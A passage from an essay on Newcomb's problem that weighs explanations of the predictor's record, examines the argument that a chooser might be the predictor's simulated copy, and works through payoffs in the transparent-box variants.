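Here E is one explanation, and the sum runs over all of them. Only the ratios between the priors matter, so the starting weights don't have to add up to one. The weights below are invented. Before the first game, luck has a thousand times the weight of conjuring, conjuring and a 99% accurate judge have equal weight, and an explanation's weight is divided by a thousand for each new kind of thing it requires.

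| Explanation | Prior weight | Probability of the record | Product | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 1,000,000 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ | 6 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Conjuring | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 73.2% |
| Judge of character, 99% accurate | 1,000 | 0.366 | 366 | 26.8% |
| Simulation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.07% |
| Time travel | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00007% |

Let q be the probability that your choice causes the contents of the box, which is the case if Omega is a conjuror or a time traveller. Taking one box then gets you $999,000 more than taking both. If the contents don't depend causally on your choice, it gets you $1,000 less. Under CDT, the advantage of taking one box is:

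q × $999,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

With q at 73.2%, this comes to about $730,500. The calculation assumes that your choice has no effect if the being simulates you, which is the assumption least favourable to one-boxing. The result is Weber's rule again, with the chance that the being moves last now estimated from its record.

The exact priors hardly matter with a million dollars at stake, because q need only exceed one in a thousand to favor taking one box. You would take both boxes only if you started out thinking conjuring about 2,700 times less likely than a 99% accurate judge. The example also favors the judge explanation, because 99% accuracy fits the record well. Someone who had no idea how accurate a judge would be, and so spread her belief evenly from 0 to 100%, would give a judge only a 1 in 101 chance of producing the record. Her posterior probability for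 conjuring would be about 99%.

Occam's razor is less helpful in deciding between conjuring and simulation, because what counts as a new kind of thing depends on what you already accept. Someone who accepts that Omega came from another galaxy may see a machine that runs human minds as only a small further assumption. If simulation starts with the same weight as conjuring, each ends up at 42% and the judge at 15%. The 42% chance of conjuring would by itself still make one-boxing worth about $422,000 more than two-boxing.

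An evidential decision theorist can skip all of this. Once he has ruled out luck, he expects the box's contents to match his choice under every explanation in the table, so he takes one box.

### Choices that affect the past

One possible explanation of the record is that choices can affect the past, but a hundred correct predictions don't easily justify believing this. Leslie (1991) remarks that there would be no paradox if people knew that taking one box caused the predictor to have foreseen it.

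*Why Bayesians should two-box in a one-shot*, a LessWrong post, argues that the evidence instead supports taking both boxes. You have seen Omega succeed at most a hundred times, but you have seen vastly more events that nothing in their future seemed to influence. If you rely strictly on observation, you should therefore be more confident that your choice can't affect the past than that Omega has predicted it correctly. The post accepts that you should take one box if the predictor is infallible, but no finite record could justify complete certainty that it is.

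The post is right about time travel, which by itself adds about 73 cents to the value of taking one box in the example above. But Omega could keep predicting correctly without any influence on the past. One commenter asked what probability the post would give to Omega changing the contents at the moment you choose. Another pointed out that, even if causes never run backwards, the million is more likely to be there if you take one box, because Omega's prediction and your choice both depend on how you make decisions. A two-boxer can accept this second point, but she then has to argue that such a connection is no reason to take one box, and the number of ordinary events she has seen doesn't support that argument.

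Wolpert and Benford discuss the argument that a perfect predictor would amount to a time machine. They answer that Nozick set backward causation aside and required only that the predictor be highly accurate. Newcomb seems not to have worried about the mechanism. Benford, who worked with him, recalls that Newcomb would just take the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.

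In 1998 Schmidt tried to show that Newcomb's problem is not physical nonsense by describing a scenario he considered physically plausible. He argued that a problem with a highly accurate predictor is best seen as backward causation. Neal finds no backward causation in the scenario, at least in the ordinary sense. Schmidt also gives the chooser only one minute to decide. Neal comments that Schmidt's paper, which clearly took more than a minute to write, refutes itself if the argument really needs such a short limit.

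### Suspecting a trick

Crowley thought that anyone who met a being like Omega in real life would conclude that it was cheating. He inferred that you should take one box whenever you don't know how the predictor works, with "no decision theory trickery needed". Weber's explanation of one-boxing doesn't need an unusual theory of choice either.

McKay made a similar case in 2004. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, reports her view that such a successful predictor should make you less sure that your choice has no influence on the box. It might even make you doubt that the predictor had finished acting before you chose. McKay considered backward causation but thought it raised too many new problems. She preferred the possibility that "there is some very cleverly arranged cheating going on".

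However, not every kind of cheating favours one box. Omega might have hired the hundred players as stooges, which is common in conjuring acts and would also produce the record with certainty. If you are the first genuine player, the record gives you no reason to think that your choice is connected with what is in the box, and you should take both. If nine-tenths of the weight for conjuring in the earlier example belongs to stooges, q falls to 7.3% and the advantage of one-boxing to about $72,000. One-boxing is still better, but only because the prize is so much larger than the visible sum. Crowley's inference therefore needs some probability for a late change to the box, not just a general suspicion of trickery.

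### Fighting the hypothetical

Many philosophers would say that all this misses the point. In Yudkowsky's story, Omega has already flown off when you choose, so someone who suspects that the boxes' contents will change is refusing to accept the story. It is like being asked by a physics teacher how long a ball takes to fall in a vacuum and replying that there may still be some air.

Readers made this objection in both LessWrong discussions. One called cousin_it's list of predictors a creative attempt to avoid really considering the problem. A commenter on *Why Bayesians should two-box in a one-shot* explained that "Omega" is shorthand for "please accept this part of the thought experiment as a premise". The psychologists Shafir and Tversky excluded trickery at the start, which left them with two interpretations, that the predictor is an excellent judge of character or that it has supernatural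 powers. They thought you should take both boxes under the first interpretation.

Slezak also objects that McKay isn't free to retell the story in a way that removes the puzzle. He compares the problem to Escher's picture of a staircase that climbs in a loop. If you found such a staircase in a real building, you would look for the trick, but the trick wouldn't explain what is odd about the picture. Slezak thinks the situation in Newcomb's problem is impossible, like the staircase. In his view, the predictor reflects your own decision back at you, so in trying to outguess it you are playing against yourself, and there is no right choice.

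The objection succeeds against Crowley's claim that uncertainty about the method settles Newcomb's problem. The chooser in Newcomb's problem is supposed to know that the contents won't change, and someone who suspects a trick doesn't know that. McKay and Crowley may be right about what a sensible person would believe if she met Omega. But that is a question about evidence, and defenders of CDT and EDT could agree on the answer and still disagree about whether to take one box or both.

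The stipulation has to be very strong, though. Neal requires players to have such good evidence about the set-up that they ignore the possibility of being mistaken. You can safely ignore a one-in-a-thousand doubt in most decisions, but here a doubt of that size about whether the box will stay as it is makes the two options equally good under CDT. A reader who says she accepts the story but can't quite believe it may one-box for a reason unrelated to the dispute between the theories.

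A smaller prize makes this easier to detect. Suppose the opaque box holds $10,000 or nothing, and the visible sum is still $1,000. A causal decision theorist will then take one box only if she thinks the chance of a late change is above 10%, while under EDT one-boxing is better if the predictor is just over 55% accurate. If people would one-box for a million but not for $10,000, with the same excellent predictor, a slight suspicion may explain their choice. Those who one-box in both cases probably have some other reason.

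### What an honest predictor could do

If players have to rule out cheating, luck and backward causation, it isn't obvious what else could explain the predictor's record. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation satisfies everything that people naturally take the problem to specify. He also thought it pointless to ask what you should do if your earlier character already determines your choice, though he was less firm about cases where it does so less rigidly. José Luis Bermúdez isn't convinced that Mackie covered every possibility. But he doubts that sceptics will gain much from "increasingly baroque explanations" of the predictor's powers, and he challenges anyone who takes the problem seriously to describe a complete and realistic case.

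Pollock, in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, thinks that asking how the predictor works supports a form of CDT. In one of his cases, the predictor reads a gene that inclines people towards one choice or the other, and you can pay $500 for a test that shows which variant you have. Pollock says that you should take both boxes whatever the result, so you should skip the test, take both boxes and keep the $500. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies that choosing without the test and choosing after it are different problems. Your choice is evidence about what is in the box, but it adds nothing once you have learned this from the test. He therefore sees nothing wrong with taking one box without the test and both after it.

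Neal answers Bermúdez's challenge with predictors that sort people into categories. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading. The predictor might have church membership lists, library records or everyone's bowling scores. It gets 80% of its predictions right, far more than EDT needs to recommend taking one box. As you reach for both boxes, you expect the opaque one to be empty, but you don't know which facts about you led the predictor to leave it empty. Neal argues that taking both is best whichever facts they were, so it is also best when you don't know. He suspects that people find this hard to see because they can't picture so many possible connections at once.

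Neal doesn't think a predictor could reach an accuracy of, say, 99.99% by sorting people into categories. Statistical methods depend on other people who resemble you, and nobody resembles you closely once the predictor considers the details of your brain. Some people also waver, and their choice might depend on whether they recall a certain memory or whether their pencil breaks halfway through a calculation. Neal argues that a predictor would have to simulate these people's thoughts in detail, along with the room they are sitting in, to predict them correctly. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's remark that people with firm opinions are easy to predict, because Neal wants a predictor that is also right about people without firm opinions.

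Omega's record doesn't show that it is this accurate. A predictor that is right only 97% of the time has about a 5% chance of a hundred successes in a row. To rule out every accuracy below 99.99% with the same confidence, you would need about 30,000 straight successes. If you exclude conjuring and time travel from the earlier example and keep the other weights, the 99% accurate judge has a posterior probability of 99.7%. Simulation would become as probable as the judge only after nearly 700 straight successes. So Neal's argument applies to versions of the problem that stipulate near-perfect accuracy, but someone who has seen Omega succeed a hundred times could still reasonably think that it was just very good at reading people. The difference matters to a causal decision theorist because she may have a reason to take one box if the predictor is running a copy of her and she can't tell whether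 she is the copy.

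## A predictor that simulates the chooser

If a predictor predicts your choice by running a copy of you, the copy must choose before the predictor fills the real box. You remember hearing the rules and sitting down in front of the boxes, and the copy seems to remember this too. If you can't tell which of the two you are, your choice may determine whether the predictor puts the million in the box. According to the simulation argument, this possibility gives even a causal decision theorist a good reason to take one box.

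### How the argument works

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post by a mathematics student, sets out the order of events for a real chooser, Agent A, and her copy, Agent B. Omega scans A and runs B in a simulation of the room with the boxes. It tells B that it has already made its prediction, although it hasn't. Omega then fills the real box or leaves it empty, depending on what B chooses. A makes her choice after that. Nothing in this sequence influences the past, because B's choice has already determined what is in the box by the time A decides how many boxes to take.

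The argument relies on five premises:

1. The predictor runs a copy of you in order to predict your choice.
2. The copy is conscious.
3. Neither you nor the copy can tell which of you is real.
4. The copy's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.
5. The copy wants the real chooser to get the money.

Several people thought of the argument independently. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gave an early statement of it and mentioned that the journal *Mind* had rejected his paper on it twenty years before. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought of it around 2002 and published it on his blog in 2005 as *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*. He had previously thought the problem contradicted itself, and was pleased to find a way to take one box without believing that the future affects the past. David Lewis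 came close in 1979, when he wrote that a good way to predict whether he would take his thousand was to put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament. In his 2026 paper, Neal finds it strange that writers could describe such a simulation without noticing that the chooser might be the replica.

Aaronson returned to the argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), where he calls it the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him. He asks the reader to imagine two entities with the same interests, "tethered together", one of flesh and blood and one inside the predictor. If you are the one inside the predictor, your decision affects what the predictor does through ordinary causation.

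The argument also weakens the case for two-boxing that appeals to a friend who can see into the opaque box and would recommend taking both boxes whatever she saw. If you are the copy, there may be no friend, and the predictor has not yet filled the real box. Neal adds that a friend who is there and understands the situation will tell you to take one box. I think that is true only if she is as unsure as you are about whether she is in the simulation. A friend who knew that you were the real chooser would still tell you to take both, but you can't follow that advice in advance because you don't know that you are the real chooser.

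### What one-boxing is worth

Neal works out what the real chooser gets in each of four possible situations:

| | You are real and the copy took one box | You are real and the copy took both | You are the copy and the real chooser will take one box | You are the copy and the real chooser will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
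| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates, since it is worse in the last two columns. Now let q be your degree of belief that you are the copy. CDT recommends one-boxing if

q × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

which is true whenever q is above 1/1001. The threshold for a conjuror who changes the box after you choose was very slightly higher, at one in a thousand. Someone who takes one box from a conjuror gives up the visible $1,000 to get the million. If the copy takes one box, this costs the real chooser nothing, because she can still take both.

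If you think you are equally likely to be the chooser or the copy, one-boxing is worth $500,000 − $500 = $499,500 more than two-boxing. An even split is the natural starting point with one chooser and one copy, though people disagree about how to divide the probability when the predictor is fallible or runs several copies. The mathematics student also assumes an even split, and treats the other agent as equally likely to take one box or both, which makes two-boxing worth $250,750 and one-boxing $750,250. The difference is still $499,500, and the bottom row of the table shows that it doesn't depend on what you assume about the other agent.

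Neal finds that, for a predictor with accuracy R, the expected gain from one-boxing rather than two-boxing is $999,000 × R under EDT, about twice the causal figure when R is close to one. An evidential decision theorist takes into account how likely the other chooser is to make the same choice, while a causal decision theorist counts only the effects of her own choice. But if the real and simulated choosers both take one box instead of both taking two, the real one gains 2 × $499,500 = $999,000.

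The student also applies the idea to a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $1,000,000, provided it predicts you would have paid after tails. A causal decision theorist who hears that the coin landed tails would normally refuse, since paying gets her nothing. But suppose Omega runs a copy of you only after heads, and tells the copy that the coin landed tails. If you think you are equally likely to be the copy or the real person, paying is worth $499,950 more than refusing.

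### Does a good prediction require a copy?

Aaronson argues that predicting a choice requires simulating the chooser, because people can base a choice on anything they like. In his blog post, a player who is annoyed with the predictor remembers Andrew, a counsellor at Camp Kirkville who scolded him for hiding candy bars. He counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because the number is odd. A predictor could foresee this only by foreseeing the memory. Aaronson therefore calls predicting your choice a "you-complete" problem. In computer science, a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it would also solve every other problem in the class. Similarly, anyone who can reliably predict how many boxes you will take should be able to predict anything else about you.

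A reader called Wolfgang objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which may depend on a small part of your brain. Another reader doubted that people can base a choice on any arbitrary aspect of their experience, since their minds have limits. Aaronson then clarified that the predictor has to predict only your choice and whatever it might be sensitive to. The copy therefore has to exist at least while you are choosing.

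Aaronson also defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. By that definition, a successful predictor contains another you. But it doesn't follow that this other you has any experiences, and if it has none, it would be hard to seriously wonder whether you are it.

People can predict the output of some computer programs without running them. In the comments on *Omega lies*, another LessWrong post, one reader gave a function whose output many programmers could work out without going through its steps. Another pointed out that you can tell where a cannonball will land without simulating it. Their opponents replied that these predictions also use a model, though a very compressed one. They added that some questions with short answers need a great deal of computation, such as the colour of a single pixel in a huge picture of the Mandelbrot set, a fractal.

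Some people's choices are probably easy to predict, like the cannonball, and others hard, like the pixel. To predict a philosopher who has defended two-boxing in print for thirty years, a predictor would need to model little more than her opinion. A player who chooses by counting the letters in a counsellor's name is much harder to predict. But if you are never going to choose that way, the fact that you could doesn't show that a predictor needs a copy of you.

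In 2006 Neal thought that simulation was the only plausible way to predict such choices accurately, and that anyone who took the paradox seriously should at least hint at an alternative. His predictors that sort people into categories are one alternative, and he now thinks that only nearly perfect prediction requires simulation.

Neal isn't sure that such a simulation is possible. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person, so the answer depends on whether human thought is sensitive to details too fine to measure. He suspects that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being quite similar to you, but that for some people the copy would have a significant chance of choosing differently. The predictor would also have to finish before you start deliberating. Neal suggests that it could run the simulation faster than real life, or put you in a strong gravitational field that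 slows time for you while it works.

### Could you tell that you were the copy?

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works rather than on what it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of your thinking would be conscious. It would also be unable to tell that it was a simulation, provided the predictor had also simulated the room. Aaronson imagines a player who pinches himself to prove that he is real, and points out that the simulated copy would do the same.

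Someone who rejects functionalism might think that the copy is what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves like a conscious person but has no experiences. Such a person knows that they have experiences, so they could conclude that they are the real chooser. Neal accepts this reasoning for people who reject functionalism, and thinks they should treat the simulator like any other predictor that merely has information about them and take both boxes.

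However, the zombie would go through the same reasoning. It would announce that it was conscious and therefore real, and it would "take" both boxes, so the real chooser would find the opaque box empty. She is still right that she is real, though one-boxers may think the empty box discredits her reasoning. By the time she reaches that conclusion, she can no longer influence what the zombie did. She is in the same position as any two-boxer who expects an empty box and still sees no reason to leave $1,000 behind. A simulation that isn't conscious therefore doesn't settle the dispute between CDT and EDT.

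*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* suggests that a chooser should perhaps identify with the prediction even if the predictor doesn't literally simulate her. One possible justification is that whether you should identify with something depends only on its behaviour or function. If the prediction will match your act exactly, perhaps you should treat it as an exact copy of you. We would then not need to show that the predictor runs a conscious simulation. But premise 3 would be much harder to believe, because I can imagine being unsure whether I am a person or a detailed simulation of one, but not whether I am a prediction written in a notebook.

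Digital choosers would be easier to copy. Neal observes that if the player were an artificial intelligence on an ordinary computer, the predictor could copy it, run the copy in identical artificial surroundings, and so predict its choice perfectly. But he isn't sure that the right choice for such a player is also right for a human. For example, it isn't clear whether two computers running the same mind in identical surroundings produce two conscious beings or one. If they produce only one, it is hard to say what that being would be uncertain about when it wondered which of the two it was.

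### Whose money does the copy want?

The copy will never spend any money, and the predictor will probably end the simulation soon after the copy chooses. If the copy cares only about itself, its choice makes no difference to anything it values. You should then decide as if you were the real chooser, because your choice matters to you only if you are. Neal accepts that CDT would again recommend taking both boxes.

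He doesn't think anyone would be so indifferent, because the copy's thoughts are nearly identical to the real chooser's and the copy is never sure that it isn't the real chooser. He also doubts that the indifference is coherent. A selfish person cares about her future self, who will be somewhat different from who she is now. If she cares only about who she is at this instant, she has no reason to care about her future either, and nearly every decision is about the future.

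I don't find that last argument decisive. Someone who saves for her retirement expects to be the person who retires and to remember having saved. The copy has no such connection with the real chooser, who will never remember what the copy thought about the boxes. A selfish person could consistently care about the people she will become but not about other people, however closely they resemble her.

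But the argument doesn't require the copy to care very much about the real chooser. Suppose the copy values a dollar in the real chooser's pocket at a fraction c of what it would value a dollar in its own. With an even chance of being the copy, you should take one box if c × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which is true if c is above one in a thousand. Most people care about a close friend at least that much. Neal suggested another solution in 2006. If you had intended to give the money to charity all along, the copy and the real chooser would want exactly the same thing.

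Newcomb's problem usually says that you care only about how much money you get. Once there is also a simulated you, this could mean the money that you personally receive or the money that the real chooser receives. Aaronson chose the second meaning when a reader asked about the simulated boxes, answering that even a simulated player's goal is, by assumption, to maximise the real player's earnings. The mathematics student makes the same assumption but admits that the theory may fail here. In its defence, the student says that you would want an agent you designed to behave this way. That is a good reason to make your copies loyal before anybody scans you, but it doesn't give a selfish copy a reason to become loyal.

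Some readers of *Omega lies* considered a copy that values simulated dollars as highly as real ones and cares only about its own. Such a copy should take both simulated boxes. Others thought the copy wouldn't gain anything from simulated money, or wouldn't exist long enough to enjoy it. One reader worried that if there is a 50% chance that Omega will switch you off once you answer, you might prefer to delay answering. Delaying would be sensible for a copy that feared being switched off, but Omega would then have no prediction to make, and the story would no longer be Newcomb's problem.

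### Is the predictor lying to the copy?

Omega is supposed to be completely trustworthy, but *Omega lies* points out that Omega tells the copy that Omega has already made its decision when it hasn't yet. The simulation argument depends on the copy believing this statement, or at least being unable to rule it out.

One reader proposed an alternative in which Omega tells each chooser that she is either in a simulation, which will show how she responds, or in the real world, where it has already predicted what she will do. This would be true for both the simulated and the real chooser. However, Omega would also be telling the chooser that the contents of the real box may still depend on her, so a causal decision theorist who cares about the real chooser's money can take one box without abandoning any principle.

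Another reader thought that Omega doesn't lie in the original version either, because what it says is true in the simulated world. In counterfactual mugging, the simulated coin has landed tails. This reasoning works for the coin, and it would work for a claim that the copy's box has already been filled or left empty. It doesn't work for the claim that Omega has already predicted the copy's choice, unless Omega ran an even earlier copy to find out what this one would do.

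If the predictor works out how you would respond to an announcement without simulating anyone, it does not lie. One commenter remarked that estimating what would happen in a hypothetical situation is hardly lying. The predictor also does not lie if the copy is a zombie, since there is nobody to deceive. So the objection applies only if the copy is conscious, which is also when the simulation argument is strongest.

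The lie matters mainly because it conflicts with the rules of the problem. Neal stipulates that players believe they know everything about the set-up, including that the predictor fills the boxes before they deliberate. Someone who thinks she might be the copy doesn't believe this. Neal recognises the difficulty. He thinks that Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible if we insist on this rule, but that if players can be unsure whether they are real, the problem is possible and they should take one box.

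I think Neal's argument differs from refusing to accept the story, as a player does when she suspects Omega of a conjuring trick. She doubts something the story tells her, whereas Neal starts from the predictor's stated accuracy and asks what would have to be true for it to be so accurate. In 2006 he compared the problem to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent answers in Chinese by following a computer program's rules by hand. Neal objected that the man would have to be about a billion times faster than any real person, so we can infer little about what would be going on in his head from what we know about real people. Similarly, someone who grants that a predictor can reproduce her thoughts shouldn't assume that she is the only one having them.

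### One decision or two

Gary Drescher, Yudkowsky and Spohn have each defended one-boxing on the ground that your decision influences the prediction in some sense that isn't merely evidential. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* sketches one such argument, in which you choose an abstract fact about what your decision will be, and this fact affects both how many boxes you take and what the predictor puts in the opaque one. Under the simulation argument, you control only one of these, depending on whether you are the real chooser or the simulation.

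If a single decision fixes both your act and a perfect predictor's prediction, you are choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, however likely you are to be the simulated copy. In the simulation argument, that probability can change which choice is better. Suppose the opaque box can hold only $5,000 and you think there is a 10% chance that you are the copy. Taking only the opaque box has an expected gain of $500 from the chance that you are the copy and an expected loss of $900 from the chance that you are real, so you should take both boxes. If you thought one decision fixed both the act and the prediction, you would take only the opaque box, because you would get $5,000 instead of $1,000.

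Readers of *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* sometimes confused these positions. One objected that the proposal let a present choice affect an earlier prediction, which CDT doesn't allow. Neal replied in the comments that you don't need to think of the two decisions as "entangled" and can instead treat the real chooser and the copy as two different people who will probably choose alike if the simulation is good. Not knowing which of them you are is strange, but people are often ignorant of their place in the world in less drastic ways. For example, you might know from family stories that you are descended from someone famous without knowing whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

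Keeping the two decisions separate avoids Neal's objection to Spohn, which was that people reconsider and so can't always have made their decision before the prediction. A copy can reconsider too, and the predictor will fill the box according to the copy's final decision.

Both approaches also avoid EDT's trouble with cases like Nozick's, in which a man is tempted to give up graduate school because scholarly people tend to carry a fatal gene. Philosophers who think that one decision fixes both the act and the prediction often want a theory that recommends one-boxing without also recommending that the man give up graduate school. The simulation argument also gives him no reason to do so, because a gene doesn't run a copy of him to find out what he will choose.

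The disadvantage is that an agent using causal decision theory (CDT) has to know what counts as a copy. A commenter on *Omega lies* asked why a simulation should count but not a prediction, and what to do about simulations that are imprecise or encrypted. The commenter preferred updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent considers how strongly its decision is logically correlated with everything else that might depend on it, and so doesn't have to identify copies. Another reader replied that UDT was no better off, because nobody knew how to work out those correlations either. The first commenter answered that any agent has to handle logical uncertainty, while CDT alone would also need a way to find copies.

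### Predictors who simulate nobody

Many one-boxers would leave the $1,000 behind even if the predictor were just a good judge of character. The simulation argument doesn't support that choice, because such a predictor creates no copy that the chooser might be. If one-boxing is still right, it must be right for some other reason, which would probably also apply to a predictor that runs simulations. It is then unclear why one-boxers would need the simulation argument.

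Neal thinks this limitation helps CDT. People feel most strongly that they should take one box when the predictor is almost never wrong, and he holds that only a simulator could be so accurate. Since CDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing against a simulator, the feeling doesn't favor EDT over CDT. This argument answers people who one-box only when the predictor is nearly perfect, but it won't persuade someone who would also one-box against a 90% accurate predictor that she knows has simulated nobody.

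Players who don't know the predictor's method may still have to account for simulation. In the earlier example of Omega's hundred successes, excluding conjuring and time travel left a 99.7% probability that Omega was a good judge of character and about 0.27% that it used simulation. If you think you are equally likely to be the chooser or the copy whenever there is a copy, your probability of being the copy is about 0.14%. This is just above the threshold of 1/1001, so CDT favours taking one box, by about $360. With a prize of $10,000, the threshold rises to 1/11 and CDT favours taking both boxes, by about $985.

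Wolfgang, the reader who doubted that prediction requires a full copy, also asked Aaronson what would happen if his solution became famous. The predictor would only need to check whether a player knew and accepted the argument. It would expect nearly everyone to take one box, so it would fill nearly every box without simulating anyone, and players would do better to take both. Aaronson replied that "the Predictor business is brutal".

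I think the point is more serious than that reply suggests. Someone who takes one box because she might be a copy has a settled, understandable reason, so she is easy to predict without a copy. The more firmly she accepts the argument, the less likely she is to be a simulation. If the prize is a million dollars, the argument still works as long as she thinks the chance that she is the copy is above 1 in 1,001. For a prize of $10,000, she would need to think the chance was above 1 in 11, which may be hard to believe if she knows how predictable she is.

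## Transparent boxes: can a simulated chooser rely on a commitment?

In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, you can see what is in both boxes. The small box holds $1,000. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, the predictor puts $1 million in the big box if and only if it predicts that you would take only that box after seeing the million. If you see the million, should you leave the $1,000 behind?

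CDT recommends taking both boxes, as it does when the big box is opaque, because your choice can't remove the money. EDT now recommends the same, since your choice gives you no evidence about money you can already see. Neal reports that most advocates of both theories accept this verdict. Schwarz's undergraduates were more resistant. Few of those who took one box in the ordinary problem were following EDT, and many agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also favoured taking one box when both were transparent. They argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the predictor will put the million in it.

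A follower of either causal or evidential decision theory would take both boxes on seeing the million, so a perfect predictor leaves the big box empty and he gets $1,000. An evidential decision theorist would do better not to look. He would then take only the big box, for the same reason as in the ordinary problem, and a predictor that counted this as one-boxing would fill it. He should therefore be willing to pay up to $999,000 not to look.

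### Seeing a full box

Suppose the predictor runs one conscious copy of you and shows it a big box with a million dollars inside. The predictor fills the real big box only if the copy leaves the small one behind. The copy has to see the money because the predictor wants to know what you would do if you saw it. You therefore can't infer from seeing a million dollars that the money is real, since you might be the copy, and when the copy sees the money, the predictor hasn't yet filled the real box.

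Constructor Theory's *Newcomb’s Paradox*, a page from a physics research programme, gives a general reason for this, using the example of an automaton that collects puppies. A perfect simulation must run the same algorithm on the same inputs, so neither the automaton nor its simulation can determine which one it is. The puppies are in opaque, soundproof boxes, so the automaton can't see or hear how many there are. If the boxes were transparent, the simulator would also have to supply what the automaton sees inside them.

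Your chance of being the copy depends on what you would do. Suppose the simulation is perfect, meaning that you and the copy would make the same choice on seeing a full box. If you are a settled two-boxer, the copy takes both boxes, the predictor leaves the real box empty, and the real chooser never sees a full one. So if you are a settled two-boxer and you see a million dollars, you must be the copy. If you then switch to one box, the predictor will fill the real box, and the real chooser will get at least $999,000 more.

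If you are a settled one-boxer, the copy leaves the small box, the predictor fills the real one, and the real chooser sees a million dollars too. You should then think it equally likely that you are the copy or the real chooser. If you are real, staying with one box costs you $1,000. If you are the copy, it gets the real chooser $1,000,000, instead of the $1,000 she would take on finding the big box empty. Staying is therefore better than switching by:

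½ × $999,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,000

A causal decision theorist who cares about the real chooser's money can't settle on taking both boxes, because the more firmly she intends to take both, the surer she should be that she is the copy, and the copy should take one. If this persuades her to take one box, her probability of being the copy falls to one half, which is still about 500 times what she needs to favour one box. If she is undecided, the probability is somewhere in between, so anyone who sees a full box should think she has at least an even chance of being the copy.

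Neal assumes that when the big box is opaque, your decision gives you no information about whether you are real. This is reasonable, because the copy and the real chooser both face a closed box whatever either of them does. The assumption doesn't hold for transparent boxes, because the copy's choice determines whether the real chooser will see a full box.

### Is the simulation you?

*Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, a LessWrong post, argues that the problem, taken literally, leaves you no choice, because if the predictor is perfect and you really are looking at a full box, you will take one box. To make this a decision problem, you have to relax an assumption, and the post suggests allowing that the predictor may only be simulating you seeing the full box. A reader objected that two-boxing was already consistent, since a predictor can show a full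 box to a simulated two-boxer, and wrote a short program to demonstrate this. The author replied that the reader had relaxed the same assumption without saying so, and the reader agreed that they had no dispute.

The author and readers did not settle whether the simulation is you. The author thinks people who say you could be inside the simulation are confused, because it only has to make the same decisions as you. It could even be an irrational agent with the opposite goals whose mistakes happen to produce your choices. The author adds that a perfect forgery of Michael Jackson's autograph is still a forgery. Another reader answered that there is no sharp line between you and a simulation of you, so decision theory can't have different rules for each.

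The author was writing as an outside observer who can tell the simulation from reality, and did not claim that the agent could. The argument from the full box requires only that the agent be unsure which it is in, provided the simulation is conscious and can wonder where it is. If the simulation has no experiences, CDT recommends taking both boxes, but a perfect predictor would never have shown a full box to someone who reasons this way.

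### Other rules for filling the box

The even odds and the case for switching both assume that the predictor runs one copy and shows it a full big box. A stricter predictor might run two copies, showing one a full big box and the other an empty one, and fill the big box only if both copies leave the small box. Another might run a single copy and show it an empty big box.

*Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb’s Problem*, a forum post, distinguishes four policies. A one-boxer takes one box and a two-boxer takes both, whatever they see. A conformist takes one box if the big box is full and both if it is empty. A rebel does the reverse. If the simulation is perfect, the real chooser gets:

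| Policy | One copy, sees a full box | Two copies, one sees a full box and one an empty box | One copy, sees an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Rebel | $0 | $0 | $1,001,000 |

The predictor can't simply fill the box for everyone who will take only one. Neal points out that either prediction would be wrong for a rebel and right for a conformist.

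Suppose the predictor runs only one copy of the chooser and shows it an empty box. A chooser who sees a full box then knows she is real and should take both boxes. A chooser who sees an empty box might be the copy, so if she is a causal decision theorist who cares about the real chooser, she should leave the $1,000. A real chooser who reasons this way would be a rebel and get $1,001,000.

With two copies, a causal decision theorist who considers one choice at a time can get stuck taking both boxes. Suppose she would take both whatever she saw. If she sees a full box, she knows she is a copy, but switching to one box won't help, because the other copy will still take both and the predictor will leave the real box empty. If she sees an empty box, switching would cost her $1,000 if she is real and achieve nothing by itself if she is a copy. The real chooser would be $999,000 richer if she and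 both copies switched, but neither copy can bring this about alone. A commitment made before the predictor copied her could have changed what both copies do.

A commenter on *“Fake Options” in Newcomb’s Problem* recommends taking one box even if you can see that it is empty. You may assume that Omega is wrong for once, that you are hallucinating or that you are a simulation, as long as you still take one box. The commenter adds, "And if you can manage that part properly you never actually have to." Another commenter objected that you should change your behaviour in response to new evidence. Which of them is right depends on what Omega shows its simulated copies of you. If any copy sees an empty box, following the advice can get you the million. If the copies see only full boxes, an empty box proves that you are real and won't get the million, so you should take the $1,000.

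### Which commitments survive copying?

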